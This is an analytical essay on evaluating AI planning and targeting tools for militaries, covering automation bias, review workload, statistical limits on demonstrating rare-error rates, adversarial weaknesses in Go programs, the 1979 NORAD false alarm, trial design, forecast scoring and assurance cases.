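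Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". No second team worked without the software, so nobody knows whether the officers would have made the same mistake unaided. The team did catch the error. Thirty minutes might be harmless in planning that lasts a week, but it could be disastrous if ships have already sailed.

Two biases may have been at work. A team can become anchored to an early plan, whether a person or a machine produced it, and judge later ideas by how far they depart from it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The member's remark is a clear case of automation bias, but the team's behaviour in the first half hour could have been ordinary anchoring.

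Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe automation bias as well documented in academic and operational studies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it by asking members of the public in several countries to identify aircraft, then letting them change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

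If officers behave the same way, a short course in AI might lead them to trust it too much. But the experiment compared different people rather than the same people before and after training, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging whether a campaign plan is sound.

A military could run a closer test by planting a known flaw in a plan and giving the plan to a number of staffs. Half would be told that an AI tool wrote it, and half that another officer did. Any difference in how many staffs found the flaw would measure the effect of believing the plan came from an AI tool. A further group could write its own plan before seeing the flawed one, which would show how much anchoring on the supplied plan contributes to missing the flaw.

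Even alert reviewers sometimes have little chance of catching an error. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that an American Tomahawk hit a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, killing at least 168 people. The school had once been inside the perimeter of a neighbouring naval base, but a wall had separated them for about a decade. Sources told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, and former officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. The Pentagon had given no official explanation by late March.

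If those accounts are right, errors by the people who kept the records do not excuse the system as a whole, because a commander relies on the tool, its data and its reviewers together. A reviewer who used the same outdated record to check whether the missile suited the building would have found nothing wrong. At an AI conference covered by Breaking Defense, Stanley said he wanted humans and machines to check each other's mistakes. That is sensible, but it works only if the person checking has information the machine lacks, such as a recent photograph or the school's own website.

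Reviewers may also fail to notice that a plan leaves a decision unmade, because a language model's fluent text can hide the gap. Denzel (2026) describes this problem in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, drawing on his work as a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where Claude and other models produced tidy campaign plans with balanced objectives and complete task lists.

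For example, a plan might give equal weight to reassuring an ally, preparing for war and avoiding provocation. Each paragraph could be sensible, even though the command had only enough transport aircraft for one of the three. An officer looking for errors might find none, because the fault is that nobody decided which aim comes first. Denzel writes that he has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision. This is one planner's experience, and he does not count how often it happened. He acknowledges that human staffs wrote evasive plans long before AI, but they had to work harder to make them look complete.

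### How much a staff can review

Even a careful staff may not have time to check everything. Suppose a tool produces 6,000 options, about as many as some DASH-2 tools did in an hour. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 100 staff-hours. If 30% are invalid and the reviewers catch 95% of those, 90 of the 1,800 invalid options still pass.

Review in this example cuts the invalid share from 30% to about 2%, but a staff would need 100 reviewers to keep up with the tool. Ten reviewers would have six seconds per option, barely enough to read one, so they would probably catch far fewer than 95% of the invalid options.

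Improving the tool might help less than expected. A better version might get only 3% of its options wrong, or 180 in 6,000. But if reviewers see so few mistakes that they check less carefully and catch only half, 90 bad options will pass, the same number as before.

Adding a second reviewer could reduce the 90 flawed options that passed to four or five, if that person also catches 95% and makes mistakes unrelated to the first reviewer's. If the 90 passed because of an error in a database that both reviewers trust, the second would catch none of them. A staff can gain more by giving the second reviewer a different source of information than by repeating the same check.

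A staff that needs only one plan could instead ask the software for its best 20 options and spend five minutes reviewing each, or 100 minutes in total. If 30% are invalid and reviewers again catch 95% of those, they would miss an average of 0.3 invalid options. The top 20 may contain more errors than the rest, however, because a plan can score well by breaking a rule that the software doesn't check. For example, a plan that leaves out refueling stops could show bombers arriving sooner than they really would. But even if 12 of the 20 were invalid, reviewers would miss fewer than one on average.

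A targeting staff cannot take this shortcut, because every target it strikes needs its own check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that, with Maven, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. With 12-hour shifts and 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people could spend 24 person-hours on each target, while 20 people could spend about 14 person-minutes. Many of the 2,000 were presumably moving data between systems, which software does better. Some may also have noticed things nobody asked them to look for, such as a playground beside a military building, and a smaller team has fewer chances to do so.

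### When AI finds the staff's mistakes

AI can also catch errors that people make. During one early American raid, a Maven algorithm noticed somebody hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, according to Lawfare. More than half of the early algorithms' detections were wrong, but that is tolerable if a person can quickly check each one, because spending a few seconds on a false alarm is better than missing a gunman who could kill people.

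Acting on a detection without establishing what it means is less tolerable. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that the people in the vehicle were farm workers driving home. The strike killed two of them and blew off the survivor's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish whether the vehicle was a threat.

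The Command and General Staff College makes the strongest claim about planning. In DVIDS's *More than a buzzword*, the college describes a one-day wargame in which 32 students tested their courses of action with an AI agent that worked out the effects of each turn. They completed nine turns, compared with about two in a day when using dice, and the agent reportedly uncovered blind spots in their plans. Seeing the consequences of more turns could well expose mistakes that a shorter game would miss.

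The college does not say how many blind spots were found and gives no examples that outsiders could check. Some may have resulted from the AI's rulings, since the agent that revealed the blind spots also decided what happened in the game. Instructors could have identified the real ones by asking experienced officers who had not seen the game to judge each one.

In another War College exercise, on 1 July 2025, students wrote policy proposals for a crisis that began with a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor the Donovan software brought it up. The human facilitator pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models are by design unable to make this kind of connection. One exercise with a model that is now old is far too little evidence for that. A fairer test would give current models the same papers, ask what the students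 had overlooked, and put the same question to officers who had not taken part.

Denzel's account is a more convincing example of AI helping planners to find a problem. His team had the models write several descriptions of what US Forces Japan is for. Each was coherent but failed somewhere, usually by putting one of the command's roles above another that mattered as much. The planners compared the drafts and asked why each failed, rather than asking the models for the answer. They concluded that the command had three roles that no single description could cover, and recommended that the commander accept the inconsistency.

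Using AI as a critic also makes good use of the staff's limited time. Suppose a plan has 100 parts, five of them flawed, and the software flags 80% of the flawed parts and 10% of the sound ones. The staff has about 14 flags to examine, of which four are real problems. Checking a mistaken flag wastes a few minutes, which does less harm than a mistaken recommendation that shapes the whole plan. The software still misses one flaw, and officers could miss it more easily than before if they assume that unflagged parts are sound.

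When a staff turns to the AI probably matters as well. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they put it to the software. This should reduce anchoring because the staff already has a plan of its own, but it loses some of the speed for which militaries buy these tools. A college could measure the trade-off by giving some teams the AI at the start and others only after they had drafted a plan, then comparing how long they took and how many planted flaws they left in.

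## Errors too rare to appear in tests

A trial or exercise can reveal an error only if the error happens during it. If a planning tool produces a disastrous plan once in a thousand uses, a test of twenty plans has a 98% chance of missing the error. A military that uses the tool every day will probably get a disastrous plan eventually, perhaps years after people concluded from the test that the tool was safe.

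### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tool makes a serious error with probability p each time somebody uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians conventionally ask when such a record would occur only 5% of the time. They set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve for p:

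p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool makes no errors in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is close to 3/n, unless n is small. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Independent trials without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
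| 29,956 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

A tool that makes no serious errors in twenty trials could still get one plan in eight seriously wrong. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, depending on how often people use the tool. At that rate, a staff that asks for one plan a day would get a seriously wrong one about every three years. A campaign with 13,000 targets, like the one against Iran, would have about 13 serious errors.

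A single error during the test increases the number of trials needed. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with one error, testers would need about 4,740 trials in total. They could instead fix the fault and start counting again, which would take another 2,995 trials.

### Why planning trials count for less

The formula assumes independent trials, but in planning trials testers often collect many plans for the same few problems, as they did in DASH-2. Suppose testers collect 3,000 plans by running a tool 150 times on each of 20 scenarios, and the tool has a fault that appears whenever an operation depends on a single port, as 5% of real operations do. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 scenarios depends on a single port. Repeated runs on the same scenarios don't reduce that chance, so for faults of this kind the 3,000 plans count as only 20 trials.

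The formula also assumes that the tool stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. If the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting leading AI models brought in a new model every month, testers would need to complete about 100 independent trials a day to reach 2,995 before the next model arrived.

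Finally, the trials have to resemble the war. Suppose a tool always fails when the enemy jams satellite navigation, and jamming occurs in 1 of every 5,000 test problems. The tool has a better than even chance of passing 2,995 trials without an error. If the enemy then jams navigation on one day in five, the tool will fail on those days. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use a program's test results in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software. A military preparing for an unfamiliar enemy still has much the same difficulty.

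### Two results on ultra-reliable software

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft and nuclear power. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer could conclude if software ran perfectly throughout its test. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, they calculated that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

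t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run another 10,000 is 9%. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, testers would need to have seen a billion already.

An observer who started with more confidence would need less testing, but would also need evidence to justify that confidence. If a developer's methods have produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, and the observer had no prior view of those methods, the chance that the next system succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long test without failures helps, though not dramatically.

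They show that a feasible amount of testing cannot establish that software is very reliable before it has seen a great deal of use. This does not rule out very reliable software, and they mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the required test time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

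They also examined two shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Progress slows because the common faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system in which total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

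The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority result. If three versions each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But if a shared weakness makes two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal it, and engineers would believe the system was hundreds of times safer than it was. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

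*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes one standard that gives no guidance on several published methods of predicting software reliability because their results do not warrant enough confidence. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A planning tool does not need to meet an airliner's standard, and Butler and Finelli identify an exception for systems that handle few inputs. A flight computer may handle ten inputs a second, so a small chance of failure per input soon adds up. A system that handles one input a day has far fewer chances to fail. If each test took a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the one-in-a-billion standard for such a system in 1.32 years. A planning tool seems to fit this exception because a staff may need only one plan a day, and software can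 write thousands in that time.

But somebody must decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli note. If one officer needs a day to judge a plan properly, judging 2,995 plans will take about 12 working years. If officers notice only 80% of serious errors, they must judge 3,744 plans and find no serious errors to support the same claim. A simulator can judge plans much faster, but then the test covers only the errors the simulator can represent.

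### A choice that gets one trial or none

Force structure does not provide as many answers to check. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a major war each year and keeps a force structure for 30 years. The chance of a major war in that time is 45%, so the force is more likely than not to retire untested. Peaceful years are poor tests, because a force with too few submarines gets through them as easily as a good one.

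If the country fights the war and wins, it has one trial without an error, and the upper bound on the error rate is 95%. The enemy also partly determines when the war happens. It has a reason to attack if it sees a gap in the country's forces and may otherwise wait, so a force is more likely to be tested when it has a weakness that the enemy knows about.

A ministry might want to count a tool's successes on other tasks in its favour. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar enough to building electronic flight controls for experience with one to count towards the other, and found no convincing way to measure the similarity. Pairing missiles with targets is surely even less similar to choosing a navy than those two projects are to each other, so 10,000 good pairings are weak evidence that the same tool should decide how many frigates to build.

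### An opponent who looks for the weak case

The calculations so far assume that failures occur at random, but an enemy will look for the situations in which a tool fails. Suppose a tool fails in 1 scenario in 1,000. If the enemy has a 20% chance of identifying that scenario and can bring it about, the tool's failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 20%, even though the 0.1% was accurate for randomly chosen scenarios.

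The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go. The program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's leading professionals, and a later program, KataGo, surpassed it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo. The best of these opponents won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to amateurs. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to beat several superhuman programs in the same way, without a computer's help.

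Twenty straight wins over professionals were good evidence of how the program would do against professionals, but not against an opponent that played in ways no professional would. A program's average strength therefore does not limit how badly it can do in its worst case.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and each produced a program that still lost to newly trained opponents.

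| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Train on examples of the known attack | The program never lost to the old opponent, but an adapted opponent won 92% of games |
| Alternate nine rounds of attack and defence | The program beat most earlier opponents, but a new one won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program |
| Replace the type of neural network | The new program was also vulnerable |

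The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, the strongest opponent the process produced won 42% of games when the program searched much more deeply before each move. But a developer who tested the first defence only against the old opponent would have seen a perfect score and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers behind these attacks could query a fixed copy of the program as often as they liked, which a real enemy may be unable to do because a military would try to keep its planning tool secret. Secrecy gives less protection if the tool uses a commercial model that the enemy can also buy, or if one attack works against many tools, as it did in Go. Tseng and colleagues consider Go an unusually favourable setting for building a robust program, because each player has a limited set of legal moves. An enemy in war is less restricted and can lie, hide and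 invent new weapons.

Claims of superhuman play still tend to rest on averages. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that won 946 of 1,147 rated games and beat the top-rated human by 189 games to 67. This is strong evidence that the program is better than the people who play the game. To learn how it would do against a determined enemy, a military would have to hire people to search for ways to defeat it.

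### The false alarm of November 1979

Systems can also fail in ways that nobody, including the enemy, was looking for. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Test scenario data had entered the computers that processed live warnings, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Staff had planned to test new warning software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force's *721st msg*.

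The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reconstructs what followed. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. In Robert Gates's account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and eventually reported 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

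Nobody could explain why the simulation software had reached the live display, so the Archive calls press reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The simulation apparently imitated an attack as intended. The separation between the test and the live system failed, and the test was not designed to examine that separation. Even many successful simulations beforehand would have revealed little about whether their output could reach the live screens. A planning tool that passes every trial could fail in a similar way if a practice scenario, such as an exercise's list of imaginary enemy units, entered the database for a real operation.

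NORAD then paid $16 million for a separate test facility, which GAO expected to prevent this type of false alarm, but it could not prevent others. On 3 June 1980 a faulty component generated false warnings, and engineers added a modification to recognise the fault if it recurred. According to a memo from the defence secretary published by the National Security Archive, the modification did not immediately identify a similar error three days later, and bomber crews started their engines.

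### Partial remedies

Testers can search for rare failures with a stress test, in which they delay tankers, remove airfields or move enemy units until the tool's plan fails. If only 1 scenario in 100,000 caused a failure, 10,000 random trials would have about a 10% chance of including one. A search that keeps changing the scenario in whichever way most reduces the plan's fuel margin might find one in a few hundred trials.

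Stress testing can find rare errors if the plan gets gradually worse as it approaches failure. Fuel margins usually behave that way, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that software often does not, because an obscure combination of inputs can trigger a fault with no warning in nearby cases. A language model might plan correctly for a hundred spellings of a unit's name and mistake the next one for an enemy unit. A search that finds no errors also doesn't establish an error rate, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Littlewood and Strigini therefore see stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs, and much less as a way to measure dependability.

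Testers can use importance sampling to estimate the rate of rare errors. They include dangerous conditions more often than they would occur in war, then give each resulting failure less weight. Suppose tankers break down in 1% of operations, and a tool's plans fail in 2% of those operations and never otherwise. The overall failure rate is 0.02%, so random testing would need 5,000 trials on average to produce one failure. If testers include a breakdown in 500 of 1,000 trials, about ten plans will fail. Breakdowns are 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure, and the estimated rate is (10 ÷ 50) ÷ 1,000 = 0.02%.

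Testers have to know that tanker breakdowns are dangerous and how often they happen. Maintenance records might show that a tanker breaks down in 1% of peacetime operations. If the enemy starts attacking tankers and 30% of operations lose one, the tool's failure rate rises from the estimated 0.02% to 0.6%. Nobody has comparable records for the conditions that would decide whether a force structure was right.

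Prior knowledge can replace some testing, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use it without claiming too much. An assessor states one modest belief, and the method assumes the worst about everything that the belief leaves open. For example, an assessor who is 90% sure that a tool's error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 may want to be 95% sure that it is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The worst case puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a tool that fails the standard is most likely to pass the tests. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence is

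0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

which reaches 95% after 830 trials. An assessor who started only 50% sure would need 3,270, more than the 2,995 that the simple bound requires. Most of the saving therefore comes from the initial belief. The assessor might justify 90% by pointing out that the developer's last eight tools all met the standard, since Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 9/10 after eight successes in eight. But showing that each of those tools had an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would itself have taken 29,956 clean trials per tool.

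Another approach is to test each part separately. Engineers can check a fuel calculator on a million routes overnight because its answers are either right or wrong, and they can check the software that looks up missile ranges the same way. These tests are well worth running, but they miss errors in how the parts fit together, such as one program sending distances in miles to another that takes kilometres. They also leave out the part that weighs one aim against another, because there is no list of right answers to check it against.

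A military could also have a second tool check the first. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using different versions of a program can be expected to improve reliability somewhat. The gain is smaller than it would be if the tools failed independently, because some problems are hard for every tool. Suppose 5% of problems are hard, and each tool fails on a random 20% of those and on none of the rest. Each tool then fails on 1% of all problems. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 problem in 10,000, but in this example both fail on 1 in 500.

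The remaining remedy is to limit what the tool may decide, so that less depends on its error rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Plant designers who need more safety must add separate protection. *Design for validation* recommends more generally that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot accurately determine.

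A simple separate program could reject any plan from the tool that leaves aircraft short of fuel or commits more than a tenth of the missile stock. Engineers could test this program far more thoroughly than the tool itself. Its limits will sometimes block a good plan, perhaps a bold one that would have justified buying the tool, and they protect only against harms that someone anticipated. For force structure, a ministry could use the tool's advice to guide a small trial purchase before disbanding any units, so that it could still reverse the decision for a few years.

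### Human planners face no such test

Defenders of these tools can fairly object that no general has ever produced 2,995 independent plans without a serious error. Armies appoint commanders who have fought in few wars, and sometimes none. If human staffs make serious mistakes in 20% of their plans, a tool that makes them in 10% would be an improvement, and refusing it until someone proves a rate of 0.1% would lead to avoidable deaths. Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk because human surgeons fail quite often.

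The objection changes the question from whether the tool is safe to whether it is safer than the staff. The second question is usually easier to answer when errors are common. If the true error rates are 20% and 10%, about 200 plans from each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If they are 0.2% and 0.1%, the same chance requires about 23,500 plans from each side, far more than the 2,995 clean trials in the table. If neither side makes a serious error in 100 plans each, the test shows only that each side's rate is probably below 3%, so the tool could still be much safer or much more dangerous than the staff.

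To compare the tool with the staff on the same problems, testers therefore need cases where only one of them makes a serious error. Suppose there are six such cases, and the staff fails in all six. Two equally good planners would produce a result that lopsided only about 3% of the time. Testers can find such cases faster by using hard problems, but they must choose them fairly, because famous human blunders would favour the tool and problems from the tool's stress tests would favour the staff.

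A tool with a lower error rate than human staffs may still be the riskier choice if every headquarters uses it. If 50 staffs work independently and each has a 2% chance of making a particular serious mistake, on average one will make it, and the chance that more than half do is negligible. If all 50 rely on one tool with a 1% chance of making that mistake, the expected number of bad plans falls to 0.5, but there is a 1% chance that all 50 plans are bad. An army can usually survive one bad plan but may not survive 50 with the same flaw, particularly if the enemy found the flaw first.

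## What evidence would justify each claim

No ministry will wait for thousands of clean trials before it buys a planning tool, and many uses don't require them. The evidence a buyer should ask for depends on which of the five claims the seller is making. For each claim, the table gives a test and a result that should lower the buyer's opinion of the tool.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | A result that would count against the tool |
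|---|---|---|
| The plan is viable | Software and specialists check plans for unseen problems against fuel, range, time and available forces | One plan in ten needs more fuel than the tankers carry, and the tool gives no warning |
| The tool is consistent | Testers repeat each problem many times and reword it | The ranking changes when an officer lists the same units in a different order |
| The plan does well in a model | Several teams run it in models they built from different data | Its advantage disappears in the second model |
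| The plan beats the alternatives against a thinking enemy | Motivated opponents play freely against the tool's plans and the staff's | Opponents beat the tool's plans more often than the staff's |
| The plan would do well in war | The tool states dated probabilities beforehand, and an outsider grades them | Its forecasts score worse than the staff's, or worse than simple averages from the past |

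Consistency is the easiest of these to test, but repeating the same prompt is not enough. A vendor can fix the software's random numbers so that identical wording always produces an identical plan, even if a trivial rewording would change it. Testers should therefore rename the units, list them in a different order and reword the mission. If the tool then recommends plan A 60% of the time and plan B 40%, two runs will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Testers should also change a fact that matters, such as destroying the only bridge, because a tool that recommends the same attack for every problem would pass the rewording test perfectly.

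Evidence for the fourth claim should come from games in which the opponents have freedom and a reason to win. In free play, they may do anything their forces could do in reality, and no organiser rescues the other side to keep the game on schedule. A military could pay them a bonus for each win and let them practise against a copy of the tool, as the researchers who defeated the Go programs did. It should also have a second adjudicator repeat the rulings that decided each game, because AI adjudicators change some of their rulings when they are rerun.

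### A trial worth trusting

The Air Force could learn much more from a trial like DASH-3 by changing its design. Suppose it recruits 20 experienced staffs and sets 40 problems. Each staff plans four of the problems using its normal systems, and adds the AI tool for two of them. Half the staffs start with the tool. Every problem gets one plan from a staff with the tool and one from a different staff without it, for a total of 80 plans.

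Before the test starts, the organisers write down what counts as a viable plan and how large an improvement would justify buying the tool. They leave the document with an office that has no stake in the purchase. Otherwise, they could look at ten measures afterwards and report only the one on which the tool did best. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of a lucky gain on each of ten independent measures, it has about a 40% chance of showing at least one gain.

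Officers who have never worked with the vendors write the problems and keep them sealed. The reports in the problems should be as late and contradictory as real ones, and vendors should not clean them up first. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI systems, already requires part of this: test data that testers never share with developers. These data must include cases unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs.

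Clerks put all 80 plans into one format to hide who wrote them. To test whether this worked, the organisers ask the judges to guess which plans had AI help. If the judges guess correctly for 60 of the 80, the formatting has not hidden which plans had AI help. No vendor should grade plans or choose the people who do.

The judges also record how serious each error is. Suppose the staffs without AI make 15 errors, all of which cause delays, while the staffs with AI make eight, two of which would lose most of the force. The tool looks better on a count of errors, but most commanders would prefer the 15 delays. If the Air Force tries six tools, each tool needs its own set of plans, and the report should give results for all six.

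As with wargames, 40 plans in each group would probably be enough to detect a difference of 30 percentage points, but detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take nearly 300 in each group. Running the tool alone on the same 40 problems would require few resources and would show what the staff contributes. If the tool's own plans score as well as those from staffs using it, the officers' review is not improving the plans.

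Such a trial would cost far more than DASH did, and using the staffs' normal systems would bring back the secrecy that DASH avoided. The Air Force could use cheap unclassified trials to pick two finalists, then run the full design on those.

### Scored predictions

A plan for a future war can include predictions that will soon be testable. With each plan, the tool would give probabilities for intermediate events on or by specific days. For example, it might give a 90% chance that a wing will fly at least 120 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) on day three, and an 80% chance that the force will have fired fewer than 300 long-range missiles by day ten. Someone outside the staff would record these probabilities before the operation and score them afterwards against what happened.

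The usual grade is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the tool gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

Suppose the tool makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven of the events happen. Each of those seven adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three misses adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is

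(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25

A forecaster who said 50% every time would also score 0.25, whatever happened, so the tool's confidence made its forecasts no more useful than a coin toss. If it had said 70% each time, it would have scored 0.21.

Exaggerating a probability worsens a forecaster's average score. If an event has probability q, a forecast of p receives an average penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

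Ten forecasts are too few to show that a tool is unreliable. If a tool gives each of ten events a 90% chance and those probabilities are right, seven or fewer of the events will still happen about 7% of the time. If only 70 of 100 such events happened, bad luck would be an extremely unlikely explanation, provided the events were independent. In practice, one storm could spoil 20 forecasts at once, and those 20 misses should count as little more than one.

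A low score can also reflect easy questions. If a port is open on 95% of days, a clerk who always forecasts 95% will score about 0.048. A tool that scores 0.06 on the same question looks excellent compared with 0.25 but does worse than the clerk. The staff should therefore forecast the same events, and the tool should be credited only if it beats both the staff and the historical average.

Commanders change plans, so rules set in advance must define when a forecast lapses. The rules must also cover people acting to make a forecast come true, for instance by flying 20 pointless sorties to reach a forecast of 120. Militaries could start grading forecasts in exercises now, which would help them find such faults before a war.

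Accurate forecasts don't prove that a tool chooses well. A tool could correctly estimate that its plan has a 20% chance of success, and score well for accuracy, while recommending a terrible plan. Nobody can grade the forecasts for a plan the commander rejected, because that plan was never carried out.

Accurate forecasts are the weakest evidence of good choices when the choice is about force structure. A ministry might predict sortie rates, recruitment and munitions use accurately for 20 years and still have the wrong aircraft for the war it ends up fighting. But forecasts can help test the assumptions behind a choice. If the case for a small missile stock depends on factories doubling production within a year, the ministry can ask the tool how likely that is, then place a trial order and see what happens. This would test the assumption about production, but not whether the missiles would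 defeat the enemy.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is fit for a stated use, linking each claim to its evidence. It begins with a narrow claim, such as "Brigade staffs may use this tool to plan resupply behind friendly lines." The author then divides that claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
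|---|---|---|
| Plans respect fuel and load limits | A separate program has checked a million routes | A new type of truck |
| Staffs catch most remaining errors | Staffs found 19 of 20 planted flaws | A smaller staff or a faster tempo |
| The unit data are current | Weekly checks against the units' own records | Lost communications |
| The staff uses the version that testers examined | A log of software updates | Any new AI model |

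This format makes gaps easy to see. For example, the table has no evidence about enemy attacks on the convoys, so a commander who wants to use the tool near the front needs more. The last column also shows when the staff's permission to use the tool has expired. CSET similarly recommends regular recertification and a record of every system flaw and user mistake for units that use such tools.

A well-organised case can still hide how uncertain its conclusion is. If the top claim needs all four smaller claims, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. A reader who sees good evidence for each claim may be much more confident than that. The case may also omit a necessary claim, and no calculation on the listed claims would reveal the omission.

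The larger danger is that people write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the hazards behind the fire. It also found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

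A military can reduce this danger by paying a second team to challenge the case. That team should look for missing claims and for evidence from the wrong conditions, and the document should keep its objections alongside the replies. If the same official owns the tool, writes the case and approves it, the format adds little.

### What American rules require

DoD Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), sets the Pentagon's general policy on models. It requires officials to accredit each model "for a specific intended use". The record must identify the version, acceptance criteria, data sources and limitations. A simulation accredited for comparing two missiles is therefore not automatically accredited for testing force structures.

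The instruction recommends the templates in MIL-STD-3022, a military standard. AcqNotes' *Verification, Validation and Accreditation* lists templates that include an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan and a report on the results. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), applies to models used in operational and live-fire tests.

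These rules require the right documents, but they cannot supply the knowledge of combat whose absence led to the "base of sand" complaint. They also let officials scale the effort to the importance and risk of the decision. The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over how models represent foreign forces, and each service generally has it for its own forces. It is sensible to rely on a service for the range of its aircraft, but less reassuring when the service is trying to protect that aircraft from cuts.

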